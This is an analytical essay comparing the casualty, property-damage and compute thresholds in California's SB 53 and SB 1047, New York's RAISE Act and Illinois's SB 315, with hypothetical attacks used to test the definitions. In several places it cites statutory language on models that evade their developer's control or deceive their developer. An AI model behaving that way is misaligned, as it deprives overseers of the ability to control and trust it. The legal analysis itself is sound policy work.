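# Casualty, damage and compute thresholds in American frontier AI laws

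## The laws, and why vagueness is a problem for them

Frontier AI laws regulate the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the few companies that build them. Three American states have enacted such laws: California in 2025, New York in 2025 (rewritten in 2026), and Illinois in 2026. The laws cover disasters and leave everyday harms, such as a biased hiring decision, to other law. All three use numbers to define which disasters and companies they cover. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The company's model must have taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

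To see what the casualty thresholds do, suppose a man with no training in chemistry gets expert-level help from one of these models, makes a toxic agent and releases it on a train. Nobody dies, but 51 people are seriously injured. Would anything in law be different if the number had been 50?

In California, a difference of one injury can determine whether a developer must report an incident, but the 50-person threshold applies to only one kind of incident. *California SB 53* (2025), the full statute as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. One is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term whose definition includes a threshold of more than 50 people. If the definition's other conditions are met, a developer must report an incident that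 injures 51 people within 15 days of discovering it, but has no such duty if 50 are injured. Two other kinds require only one death or bodily injury, but they cover tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and loss of control over a model, so neither applies when someone simply asks a model for help in causing harm. The last kind concerns a model that deceives its own developer.

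Very little else changes. SB 53 sets no penalty for the injuries themselves at either number, and it leaves other law in place, so victims can still sue and prosecutors can still charge the attacker. The company's advance duties, such as publishing its safety plans, apply whether or not anyone is hurt. An attack that injured 50 people would also be good evidence that the same model could contribute to one that injures 60, and the company would have to consider that in its next risk assessment.

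Whether 50 or 51 victims would meet the threshold also depends on the text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the version that New York's governor first signed, set it at "one hundred or more people", so neither number would have been enough. SB 1047, the earlier California bill, used the phrase "mass casualties" without a figure or a definition, so it was unclear whether either number would have qualified. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a think tank's guide to the California law, gives the threshold as "50 or more", which is one person too low.

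### From SB 1047 to Illinois

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), at the end of August 2024. The bill would have controlled what developers did as well as what they disclosed. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. From 2026, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. It could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, the bill's term for the disasters it addressed.

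Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. He wanted regulation based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and he convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the next bill by the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and "much narrower than its predecessor".

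That bill was SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Every developer of a frontier model, large or not, must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and ban on risky releases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, sums up the law's approach in its title: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check.

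New York started closer to SB 1047. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a "chapter amendment", a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill and the legislature then changes it. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment repeals the entire original article and substitutes one that follows SB 53's definitions almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026). The new article drops the ban on deployment and changes the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50.

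The third law is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It uses the same "more than 50" formula and restores the yearly audit by an independent third party that California had dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the date the law takes effect and January 1, 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties. The law firm's summary has the whistleblower protections starting in 2027, while the National Law Review puts them in 2028. Lawmakers cited by Dougherty (2026) estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states' laws already amount to a national standard, since developers will release the same models everywhere.

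The texts differ more in their machinery than in their definitions:

| Text | Who receives incident reports, and how soon | Who sues for penalties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attorney General, 72 hours | Attorney General | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute; 30% for later violations |
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
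| RAISE as first signed | Attorney General and the state homeland security division, 72 hours | Attorney General | $10 million; $30 million for later violations |
| RAISE as amended | New office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Attorney General | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | State emergency management agency and Attorney General, 72 hours | Attorney General | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |

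Under every law in the table, one elected official decides whether to seek penalties for a safety violation. The small exceptions are that New York's new office can itself fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, and that employees in California can sue over retaliation. Much therefore depends on how much discretion the wording gives that official.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

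American courts can refuse to enforce a law so unclear that it denies people due process. Lawyers call this defect vagueness, and courts object to it for two separate reasons.

One problem with a vague law is that it may not give fair notice. People should be able to find out what a law requires of them early enough to comply. An AI developer needs to know before it commits to a training run that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or at the latest before it releases the model.

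The other concern is arbitrary enforcement. When a law is too vague, whoever enforces it decides case by case what it requires. An attorney general could then pursue a company that had criticized her and leave its competitor alone, and neither company could show that she had misread the text. This can happen even where companies have had plenty of warning, because warning them that an official will decide later does not limit what the official can decide. The Supreme Court has tended to treat arbitrary enforcement as the more important concern. It also tolerates more imprecision in civil laws such as these than in criminal ones.

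Both could have arisen under SB 1047. A developer about to release a model would have had to decide whether it posed an "unreasonable" risk of "mass casualties", and the bill defined neither term. It also had a catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the minimum for coverage, the penalty could have reached $10 million for a first violation that caused injury or an imminent threat to public safety, and $30 million for a later one.

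SB 1047's defenders could fairly reply that negligence law depends on the word "reasonable" and that juries apply it every day. The bill also listed considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. But the word gives AI developers much less notice than it gives drivers or doctors, who can look to centuries of negligence cases for roughly what "reasonable" has meant. Nobody has yet litigated what a reasonable level of bioweapon risk is for a language model.

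The concern is somewhat urgent because these laws could realistically be challenged. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, notes that an executive order of December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Vagueness would be only one of several arguments the task force could make.

### A speed limit and "drive reasonably"

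Legal theorists describe the choice that these drafters faced as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. Drivers can check their speed on the speedometer, and officers using a radar gun will agree on whether a car exceeded the limit. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, which leaves an officer, and then perhaps a judge, to decide after the event whether the driver complied.

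The rule is better for notice and enforcement, but it is crude. A driver doing 66 on a dry, empty road at dawn breaks it, and one doing 64 in fog does not. A sensible and honest person applying the standard would get both cases right. Traffic codes use both rules and standards for this reason, and so do the frontier AI laws, often within one sentence. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk combines a rule (more than 50 people) with the standards that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. Because of those standards, the definition as a whole is not a rule, even though it contains a number.

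A precise statute limits what an attorney general can treat as an offense, but she still chooses whom to pursue. Similarly, a speed limit defines speeding, but the officer decides which speeding cars to stop.

Rules also go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws, recommends starting with compulsory transparency for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Somebody therefore needs the power to update the thresholds, and the risk of arbitrary enforcement depends partly on who holds it. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have reset the compute threshold by regulation every year. Earlier drafts of SB 53, the Future of Privacy Forum notes, let the Attorney General redefine which models and developers the law covered. The Attorney General would then have both set the thresholds and sued under them, which would have made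 them a much weaker check on enforcement. In the final text, the Department of Technology only recommends changes, and the legislature decides.

### Numbers that pick developers, numbers that pick harms

These laws use compute and revenue thresholds to determine which models and companies their duties cover. They use casualty and dollar-damage thresholds to define the harms that those duties concern.

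An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train it, a computer repeatedly runs text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, and adjusts the weights slightly. Each pass takes a huge number of additions and multiplications. One addition or multiplication is an operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of operations used to make the model. The threshold in all of these laws is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. This is a total, not a speed, although the CSIS study describes FLOPs as operations per second. SB 1047 also had a separate speed threshold, which covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations *per second*. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

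SB 53, New York's amended law and the Illinois act then divide covered developers by revenue. A "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act instead used the cost of computing, with a threshold of $100 million. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model must still report the 51 injuries on the train, but the Act provides no civil penalty if it doesn't.

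California's legislators clearly had something like fair notice in mind for these figures. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", it must consider whether a company can tell that it is covered "before beginning to train or deploy" a model, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first two bear on notice, and the third makes it harder for a company or an official to misstate the answer. The definition of catastrophic risk is not on the list for review. Even the developer figures remain unsettled. A year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi and colleagues still count which companies should be subject to such policies among the choices California faces in carrying it out.

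The harm figures are harder to apply, because most of the duties that depend on them arise before anyone has been hurt. A large developer must assess whether its model *could* contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, publish a summary of that assessment, and avoid misleading statements about the risk. To do this, the developer has to imagine an attack, estimate how bad it would be and judge how much the model would have helped, and two honest teams could reach estimates on opposite sides of 50. Nobody compares the statute's number with a real count of injured people until the incident report, after something like the train attack.

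## What the harm definitions say, clause by clause

For the train attack to count under SB 53, it has to meet every condition in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, and the number of victims is only one of them. The definition is a single long sentence. In the official text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the conditions come in this order:

1. There is a "foreseeable and material risk".
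2. The risk is that a developer's work with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) "will materially contribute" to a harm.
3. The harm is large enough: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost.
4. The harm arises from "a single incident".
5. In that incident, the model does something on a short list.

The list covers a model that gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers a model that commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The train attack fits because the man got expert-level help with a chemical weapon. If the model had instead helped him derail the train, the attack would not be covered, however many people it killed.

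The definition also excludes risks that come from information already public in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from other software that worked with the model when the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. So if the man could have found the same instructions in a library, his attack might fall outside the definition even if it injured 500 people.

### Common misreadings

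Many summaries get that sentence slightly wrong. Wharton's guide *Developments in Accountable AI* gives California's casualty threshold as "50 or more people", as does the Future of Privacy Forum, but the law says "more than 50". The guide also lists expert-level weapons assistance alongside the casualty figure, as though each were a separate way for a model to pose a catastrophic risk. On that reading, a model that could coach someone through making a nerve agent would pose a catastrophic risk even if the worst plausible attack would injure only three people.

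Legislative staff made a different mistake by leaving out serious injuries. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on September 11, opens with a synopsis that describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The same document gives the definition correctly a few pages later.

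The staff's mistake is more dangerous for a developer. A company that thinks the threshold is 50 rather than 51 might, at worst, file a report it didn't owe. But one that counts only deaths would miss a 15-day deadline after the train attack, which put 51 people in hospital and killed nobody.

Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm alert, misstates the casualty threshold in the first RAISE Act. It gives it as "more than 100 people" where the act had "one hundred or more", and it omits "serious" before "injury". New York has since repealed that version of the act.

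### The five definitions side by side

| Text | People | Money | Listed conduct | Causal words | Likelihood words | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation; no figure for weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other grave harms of "comparable severity" | "Caused or materially enabled" | None in the definition; the duties refer to "unreasonable risk" | Information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere; other software whose harmful ability the model did not materially increase; harms with no link to the developer's own handling of the model |
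| RAISE as first signed | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" | The same four types of weapon; crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | "Caused or materially enabled" | None in the definition; the duties refer to "unreasonable risk" | Harm by another person, unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable |
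| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Expert-level help with the same types of weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight; evading control | "Materially contribute" | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Information already public in similar form; lawful federal activity; other software, if the model did not materially contribute; lost equity value |
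| RAISE as amended | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's, and the statutory text supports that description. New York's clause on models that evade control is the same as California's, although one law firm's summary suggests that they differ. New York's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and California's SB 53 both use the phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

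The older texts define a critical harm, and likelihood comes up only in the duties, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of one. The newer texts define a catastrophic risk, which includes likelihood in the definition itself. This affects incident reports, because the 15-day duty covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. A company could argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen was never a catastrophic risk, and so wasn't reportable on that ground.

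The exclusion for public information changed too. SB 1047's exclusion covered information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get without a covered model. SB 53's covers information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for any general-purpose AI model. For example, a recipe for a toxin might appear only in an obscure journal from the 1970s. Under SB 1047, a court might have found that no ordinary person could reasonably have got it, so the harm would have counted. Under SB 53, the journal is public, so a developer has a fair argument that the risk is excluded. But a developer can't cite a rival's chatbot as the public source under SB 53, whereas under SB 1047 it could have cited any model too small for the bill to cover. The first RAISE Act had no such exclusion.

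California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" a second time in the whistleblower protections it added to the state's Labor Code. This version uses the same two figures but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore be protected for reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models, trained with less than 10^26 operations, even though the company has no duty to report an incident involving that model to the state.

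### "Mass casualties" and "other grave harms"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final enrolled version that both houses passed, defines critical harm in four parts. Three of them use the phrase "mass casualties", which the bill doesn't define. In ordinary use the phrase doesn't refer to a fixed number of people. A small hospital might use it for a bus crash that sends in 20 patients at once.

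Only two of the parts set a dollar threshold. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, counted if they caused either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted only if there were mass casualties. If terrorists had used a model's help to build a radiological bomb and contaminated a port, causing $2 billion in damage but hurting few people, the weapons clause would not have covered it.

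The fourth part would probably have covered the port. It was a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity" to the harms in the first three parts. It had no numerical threshold or list of conduct, so the remaining limits were the required link between the model and the harm and the exclusions in the table.

The catch-all clause covered other harms comparable in severity to those listed. That wording would have weakened a developer's argument for a narrower reading, even though courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like the items before it. A judge could easily have compared $2 billion in damage to a port with the listed $500 million. A derailment that killed 40 people would have been harder to judge, because neither "mass casualties" nor comparable severity was defined.

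There is a decent case for the catch-all, because nobody writing in 2024 could list every way a powerful model might help cause a disaster, and a closed list will miss some. SB 53 has no catch-all and misses the derailment, for example. SB 1047's supporters also expected the bill to matter only at the extremes, where a number would be less necessary, since anyone could recognize an attack that killed thousands without one. A California Assembly committee analysis described the bill as prohibiting the use of models only in "extreme cases involving unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damages".

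SB 1047 would have required developers to test in advance for critical harms, including a catch-all category of other grave harms. A company can design a test for nerve agent synthesis or attacks on the power grid, but it is much harder to design one for other grave harms, or to know when that testing is finished. After a medium-sized disaster, the Attorney General would have had to decide whether the company should have anticipated it.

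SB 1047 handled inflation better than its successors. From January 1, 2026, its dollar figures would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. The $1 billion threshold in SB 53 is fixed. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys now, so the threshold will gradually cover smaller disasters without any change in the law.

### How California went from 100 to 50

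SB 53 began with a higher casualty figure than the one it ended with. The same committee's *SB 53* analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025 describes the bill as its sponsor had amended it on July 8. By September 5 the definition had reached the form that Newsom signed:

| Part of the definition | July 8 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| People dead or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
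| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" |
| Event | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Models | Any foundation model of a large developer | Frontier models only |
| Cyberattacks | The model can carry out an attack or assist in one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
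| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |

Nearly every change made the definition narrower. The exception is the casualty threshold, which fell from 100 to 50 and so covers more disasters. Even with the lower threshold, the enacted law excludes some risks that the July version covered. Suppose a hacker uses a model to help shut down hospital systems, directing it at every step, and 150 patients die. The July version would have covered that kind of risk, but the enacted version doesn't, because a human was in charge throughout.

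The committee's September analysis gives a general reason for the narrowing: the changes were "to address opposition concerns". The opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended. The listed changes include dropping audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, adding the exclusions for public information, lost equity value and lawful federal activity, and "narrowing and refining various definitions".

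The list of concessions to the bill's opponents doesn't include the move from 100 people to 50, since opponents are unlikely to have asked for a lower threshold. The committee's account of why the bill changed therefore doesn't explain the casualty figure that three states now use. According to the committee's synopsis, the amendments it proposed in July didn't change the figure either. One guess is that supporters got the lower number in return for the narrowing elsewhere, though neither synopsis mentions such a trade.

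The new wording for money has no specific explanation either, though it fits the general entry on refining definitions. "Rights in money or property" could cover many kinds of financial loss. The enacted phrase sounds more like physical destruction, but SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", which suggests a broader reading, and excludes lost equity value in a separate section. The drafters seem to have wanted to exclude a fall in a company's share price without limiting the law to buildings and machines.

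The legislature's findings, the statements of purpose at the start of the Act, roughly explain the listed conduct, since they refer to "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". They don't explain the numbers, such as why a harm has to affect 50 people rather than 40 to be catastrophic.

Both versions of the threshold look like round numbers that legislators found acceptable, not the result of a calculation. The July version, 100 people or $1 billion, works out to $10 million per person, and the enacted version, 50 people or $1 billion, works out to $20 million. American regulators usually value preventing one death at a little over $10 million when they weigh the costs of a safety rule, so the July ratio is closer to standard practice. This is probably a coincidence, since these laws count serious injuries equally with deaths and regulators value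 preventing an injury at much less.

The change also got little public discussion late in the process. The September amendments went into print late in the week before the hearing, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

### New York and Illinois adopt California's formula

In the summer of 2025, New York's casualty threshold was 100 or more people and California's was more than 100. California then lowered its threshold to more than 50, and New York did the same in March 2026.

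New York gave a reason for adopting California's text as a whole. According to Wikipedia's article on the RAISE Act, the chapter amendment that Governor Hochul negotiated was meant to bring the law closer to the California model. That explains why the threshold changed from 100 to 50, but not why 50 would be a better threshold.

New York's replacement text widened the definition in some places and narrowed it in others. The first text, the New York State Senate's bill of 2025, covered any crime under the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including arson, when committed by an unsupervised model. The new text lists murder, assault, extortion, theft and cyberattacks, but not arson. It adds the clause on models that evade control. It also drops a paragraph that protected developers when another person had inflicted the harm. Under that paragraph, a harm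 like the train attack would have counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor", the attack was a foreseeable consequence of them, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. Part of this protection survives in the penalties section, which lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible.

Illinois could have used either formula. A separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), used the term "critical harm" with New York's original figures of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which the Daily Herald describes as modeled on the California and New York laws. At the signing, Governor Pritzker argued that states had to act because Congress and the president had not. That is a good reason for states to share a definition, since developers then have one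 set of thresholds to learn, but it would apply equally well if all three had chosen 100. The Illinois General Assembly's official text of SB 315 has no findings and goes straight from the title to the definitions.

The agreement between the three states is weaker evidence for the figure of 50 than it looks, because they do not seem to have reached it independently. It seems that California's drafters chose it between July and September 2025 and the other two states copied the sentence it was in.

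California's yearly review does not cover the harm figures, but the reviews in New York and Illinois could. New York's new office must produce an annual report from January 1, 2028 that includes any recommended updates to the law, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same by January 1, 2029. Neither provision limits which parts of the law the report can address, so either agency could recommend a different casualty figure or an inflation adjustment for the $1 billion damage figure.

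## Counting deaths, injuries and dollars

All 51 passengers in the train attack were clearly badly hurt, which made them easy to count. Real attacks hurt people to very different degrees. In March 1995, members of a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. By the most commonly repeated count, hospitals saw 5,510 patients. Doctors classed 17 as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderately ill, mostly with impaired vision. Most of the others came in because they were worried.

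About a dozen people died on the day of the Tokyo attack or soon after, and some of them were probably among the 17 critical patients. If only critical and severe cases are "serious injuries", the attack passes the threshold of more than 50 people by 4 to 16. If moderate cases also count, it passes by about a thousand.

### What makes an injury serious

Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended RAISE Act defines "serious injury", the phrase both use in their definitions of catastrophic risk. Both laws also use two other phrases for physical harm. Theft of a model's weights is reportable if it results in "bodily injury", and developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of "serious physical injury".

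Courts usually presume that a legislature that uses different words means different things. An attorney general could therefore argue that "serious injury", without "physical", includes severe psychiatric harm, such as the post-traumatic stress that many Tokyo survivors developed. The argument is weak because "the death of, or serious injury to" people most naturally refers to physical harm, but neither text rules it out.

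A court would probably start with the ordinary meaning of the words and then look at how related laws use similar ones. The battery section of California's Penal Code defines "serious bodily injury" as a serious impairment of physical condition, such as loss of consciousness, concussion, a broken bone or a wound that needs extensive stitching. The code's sentencing rules use "great bodily injury", which means a "significant or substantial physical injury". SB 1047 used that phrase in one clause, so California's drafters knew of it. In *People v. Escobar* (1992), the state's supreme court upheld a finding of great bodily injury for extensive bruises and abrasions, a neck injury and soreness that made it hard to walk.

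New York's Penal Law defines "serious physical injury" more narrowly. The injury must create a substantial risk of death, or cause death, serious and lasting disfigurement, or a "protracted" impairment of health or of an organ. If a passenger on the train breaks a wrist and it heals in six weeks, she has a serious bodily injury in California, because the statute there lists fractures, but quite possibly not a serious physical injury in New York.

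New York's Insurance Law also defines the exact phrase "serious injury", which determines which car accident victims can sue for pain and suffering. The definition includes any fracture, permanent loss of the use of an organ, and an injury that keeps someone from nearly all of their usual activities for at least 90 of the first 180 days. The Department of Financial Services, which will house New York's AI office, already oversees insurance in the state.

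### An outbreak with 45 deaths

In a hypothetical biological attack, someone uses a frontier model's expert-level help to grow and release a pathogen, and 45 people die within two weeks. Another 20 survive with lingering illnesses. Five have scarred lungs after a long hospital stay and never fully recover. Eight spend a week in hospital and are tired for two months. Seven never go to hospital but are too exhausted to work or look after themselves for four months.

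Illness almost certainly counts as injury. Biological weapons mostly work by making people ill, so if illness didn't count, the law's clause on them would cover little besides deaths. A California appeals court also held in 1986 that infecting a rape victim with herpes was great bodily injury. The definition is most naturally read as adding the dead and the seriously injured, so the question is whether at least six of the 20 survivors count as seriously injured.

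| Test | Five with scarred lungs | Eight in hospital for a week | Seven too exhausted to work | Total with the 45 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California criminal law ("serious bodily injury") | Yes | Probably | Arguable | 58 or 65 |
| New York criminal law ("serious physical injury") | Yes | Only if they were close to death | Arguable | Anywhere from 50 to 65 |
| New York Insurance Law ("serious injury") | Yes | Probably not | Yes | 57 |
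| Admission to hospital | Yes | Yes | No | 58 |

Under the strictest version of New York's criminal test, exactly 50 victims count, one short of the threshold. Under every other reading the outbreak is a reportable incident, so a careful developer would report it. But if each state's courts borrowed from their own criminal law, the same 65 victims could meet the threshold in California and not in New York, even though the two states share a definition.

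New York's standard is also hard to apply by its reporting deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, but nobody can tell whether an impairment is "protracted" until some time has passed. The developer also doesn't treat the victims, so it will learn what the health department announces, which is usually the number of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

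There is good reason to prefer hospital admission as the test of serious injury, because the figure is available within days and comes from someone other than the developer. The test is crude, since a cautious hospital may keep people overnight who turn out to be fine, and a full one may send sick people home. California already uses a similar test for workplace injuries. Employers must report an injury as serious if, among other things, it puts the worker in hospital for more than observation or tests.

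New York could adopt such a test without new legislation, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, lets the new office adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the law. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's own. A developer in California could define serious injury in its published framework. A court wouldn't have to accept that definition, but publishing it would show that the developer hadn't invented it after the event.

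California's text contains one hint in favor of a broad reading, an instruction that courts construe the Act "liberally" to carry out its purposes. New York's has no equivalent. The light burden of filing a report also favors a broad reading in California. Still, a large developer that guesses wrong has little protection. SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but not a company's failure to file a report because it miscounted the injured.

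### Deaths that come later, and deaths elsewhere

Unlike other systems for counting deaths, the AI laws set no limit on the time between an incident and a death. Federal road safety statistics include people who die within 30 days of a crash. California's murder statute presumes that a killing was not criminal if the victim dies more than three years and a day after the attack, though prosecutors can rebut that presumption.

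A late death usually doesn't change the total, because the person was already counted as seriously injured. One victim of the 1995 Tokyo attack died in 2020, after 25 years of severe disability. She would have been counted in 1995, so her death would not have added to the total. If a late death does bring the total to 51, the reporting period should start when the developer discovers that, though the text isn't explicit about this. A company that has already reported may amend its report but doesn't have to.

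Radiation is harder. Suppose a bomb packed with radioactive material exposes 12,000 people to a dose of 0.1 sieverts each. None of them feels ill. Radiation safety bodies put the lifetime risk of fatal cancer at very roughly 5 percent per sievert, so the exposure would be expected to kill about 60 of the 12,000 over several decades:

12,000 people × 0.1 sieverts × 5% per sievert = 60 deaths

Nobody could identify the 60, because thousands of people in the same group will get cancer anyway. A developer that assesses risk before release should include them, since it is estimating what an attack would do and the definition has no cutoff date. The incident-reporting duty is much less clear after a real attack, because a company could truthfully say at any time that no one has yet died or suffered a serious injury.

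California's definition refers to "people" without specifying where they are, so an outbreak that kills 51 people in Toronto meets the threshold. New York's law covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but the victims can be anywhere. SB 1047 limited the location of harm only in its clause on cyberattacks, which covered infrastructure whose loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state".

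A developer would have a weak case that California cannot require reports about deaths in Canada. The law regulates the developer, and most of the large developers are in California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has practical effects in other states.

The text also does not exclude the attacker from the count. If a man kills 50 people with a toxic agent and dies of it himself, the total is 51.

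### What counts as property damage

The dollar part of the threshold covers "damage to, or loss of, property", and the laws in California and New York add only that the property can be tangible or intangible. The phrase isn't limited to one owner, so losses to thousands of businesses can be added together if they come from a single incident.

The word "intangible" in SB 53 settles whether ruined software counts as damaged property, a question that has divided courts in insurance cases. In 2020 a federal court in Maryland held that a business had suffered "direct physical loss or damage" when ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay, ruined its files and software. In 2022 the Ohio Supreme Court held that software can't suffer physical damage because it isn't physical. SB 53 leaves out the word "physical" and expressly includes intangible property, so corrupted software should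 count, though it is much less clear what else does.

Repair costs are the easiest to count. Courts commonly measure property damage by the cost of restoring the property, or by its lost value if restoring it makes no sense. Under this approach, wages paid to staff who spend the weekend rebuilding servers after an attack should count, but the cost of new security software that leaves the company better protected than before probably shouldn't.

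A company that pays a ransom loses money, which is property. The listed conduct includes extortion, so legislators must have had ransoms in mind, but the payments are much too small to reach the damage threshold on their own. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, identified about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments made worldwide in 2023.

A thief who copies a company's customer database leaves the company with its data but without exclusive possession of it. Whether that is a "loss of property" depends on whether exclusive possession made the data valuable, as it usually does for a trade secret. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a newspaper's confidential business information was its property, even though the paper could still use it. So if a model acting on its own copied the weights of a rival company's model that had cost more than $1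 billion to develop, the rival would have a good argument that it had lost that much. Customers whose medical records leaked would have a weaker argument, because those records have no obvious price.

Whether lost business counts as lost property is the most important of the open questions, because lost sales make up much of the cost of most cyberattacks. A sale that never happened is hard to describe as property that somebody owned and lost. If legislators had wanted to include lost revenue, they could have used a phrase from federal computer crime law, described below.

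On the other side, California's Civil Code lists the goodwill of a business among the things a person can own, and the state's Code of Civil Procedure defines an injury to property as "depriving its owner of the benefit of it", which includes withholding it. A factory that can't run because hackers have locked its computers has certainly lost the benefit of them. The better view is probably that the value of lost use counts for as long as the computers are locked, but a later drop in sales does not, unless the harm to the company's reputation lasts long enough to be a loss of goodwill. A court could reasonably disagree with either conclusion.

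A fall in share price doesn't count as damage, but the exclusion is easy to miss. The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it in the definition of "catastrophic risk", but the signed law puts it in section 22757.16, just after the penalties, and again in the whistleblower provisions of the Labor Code, in section 1107.2. Both sections appear in the California Legislature's official text and in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* (2025), from a commercial statute database, lists the Labor Code section as effective from January 1, 2026. New York put the same sentence in section 1423 of its amended law.

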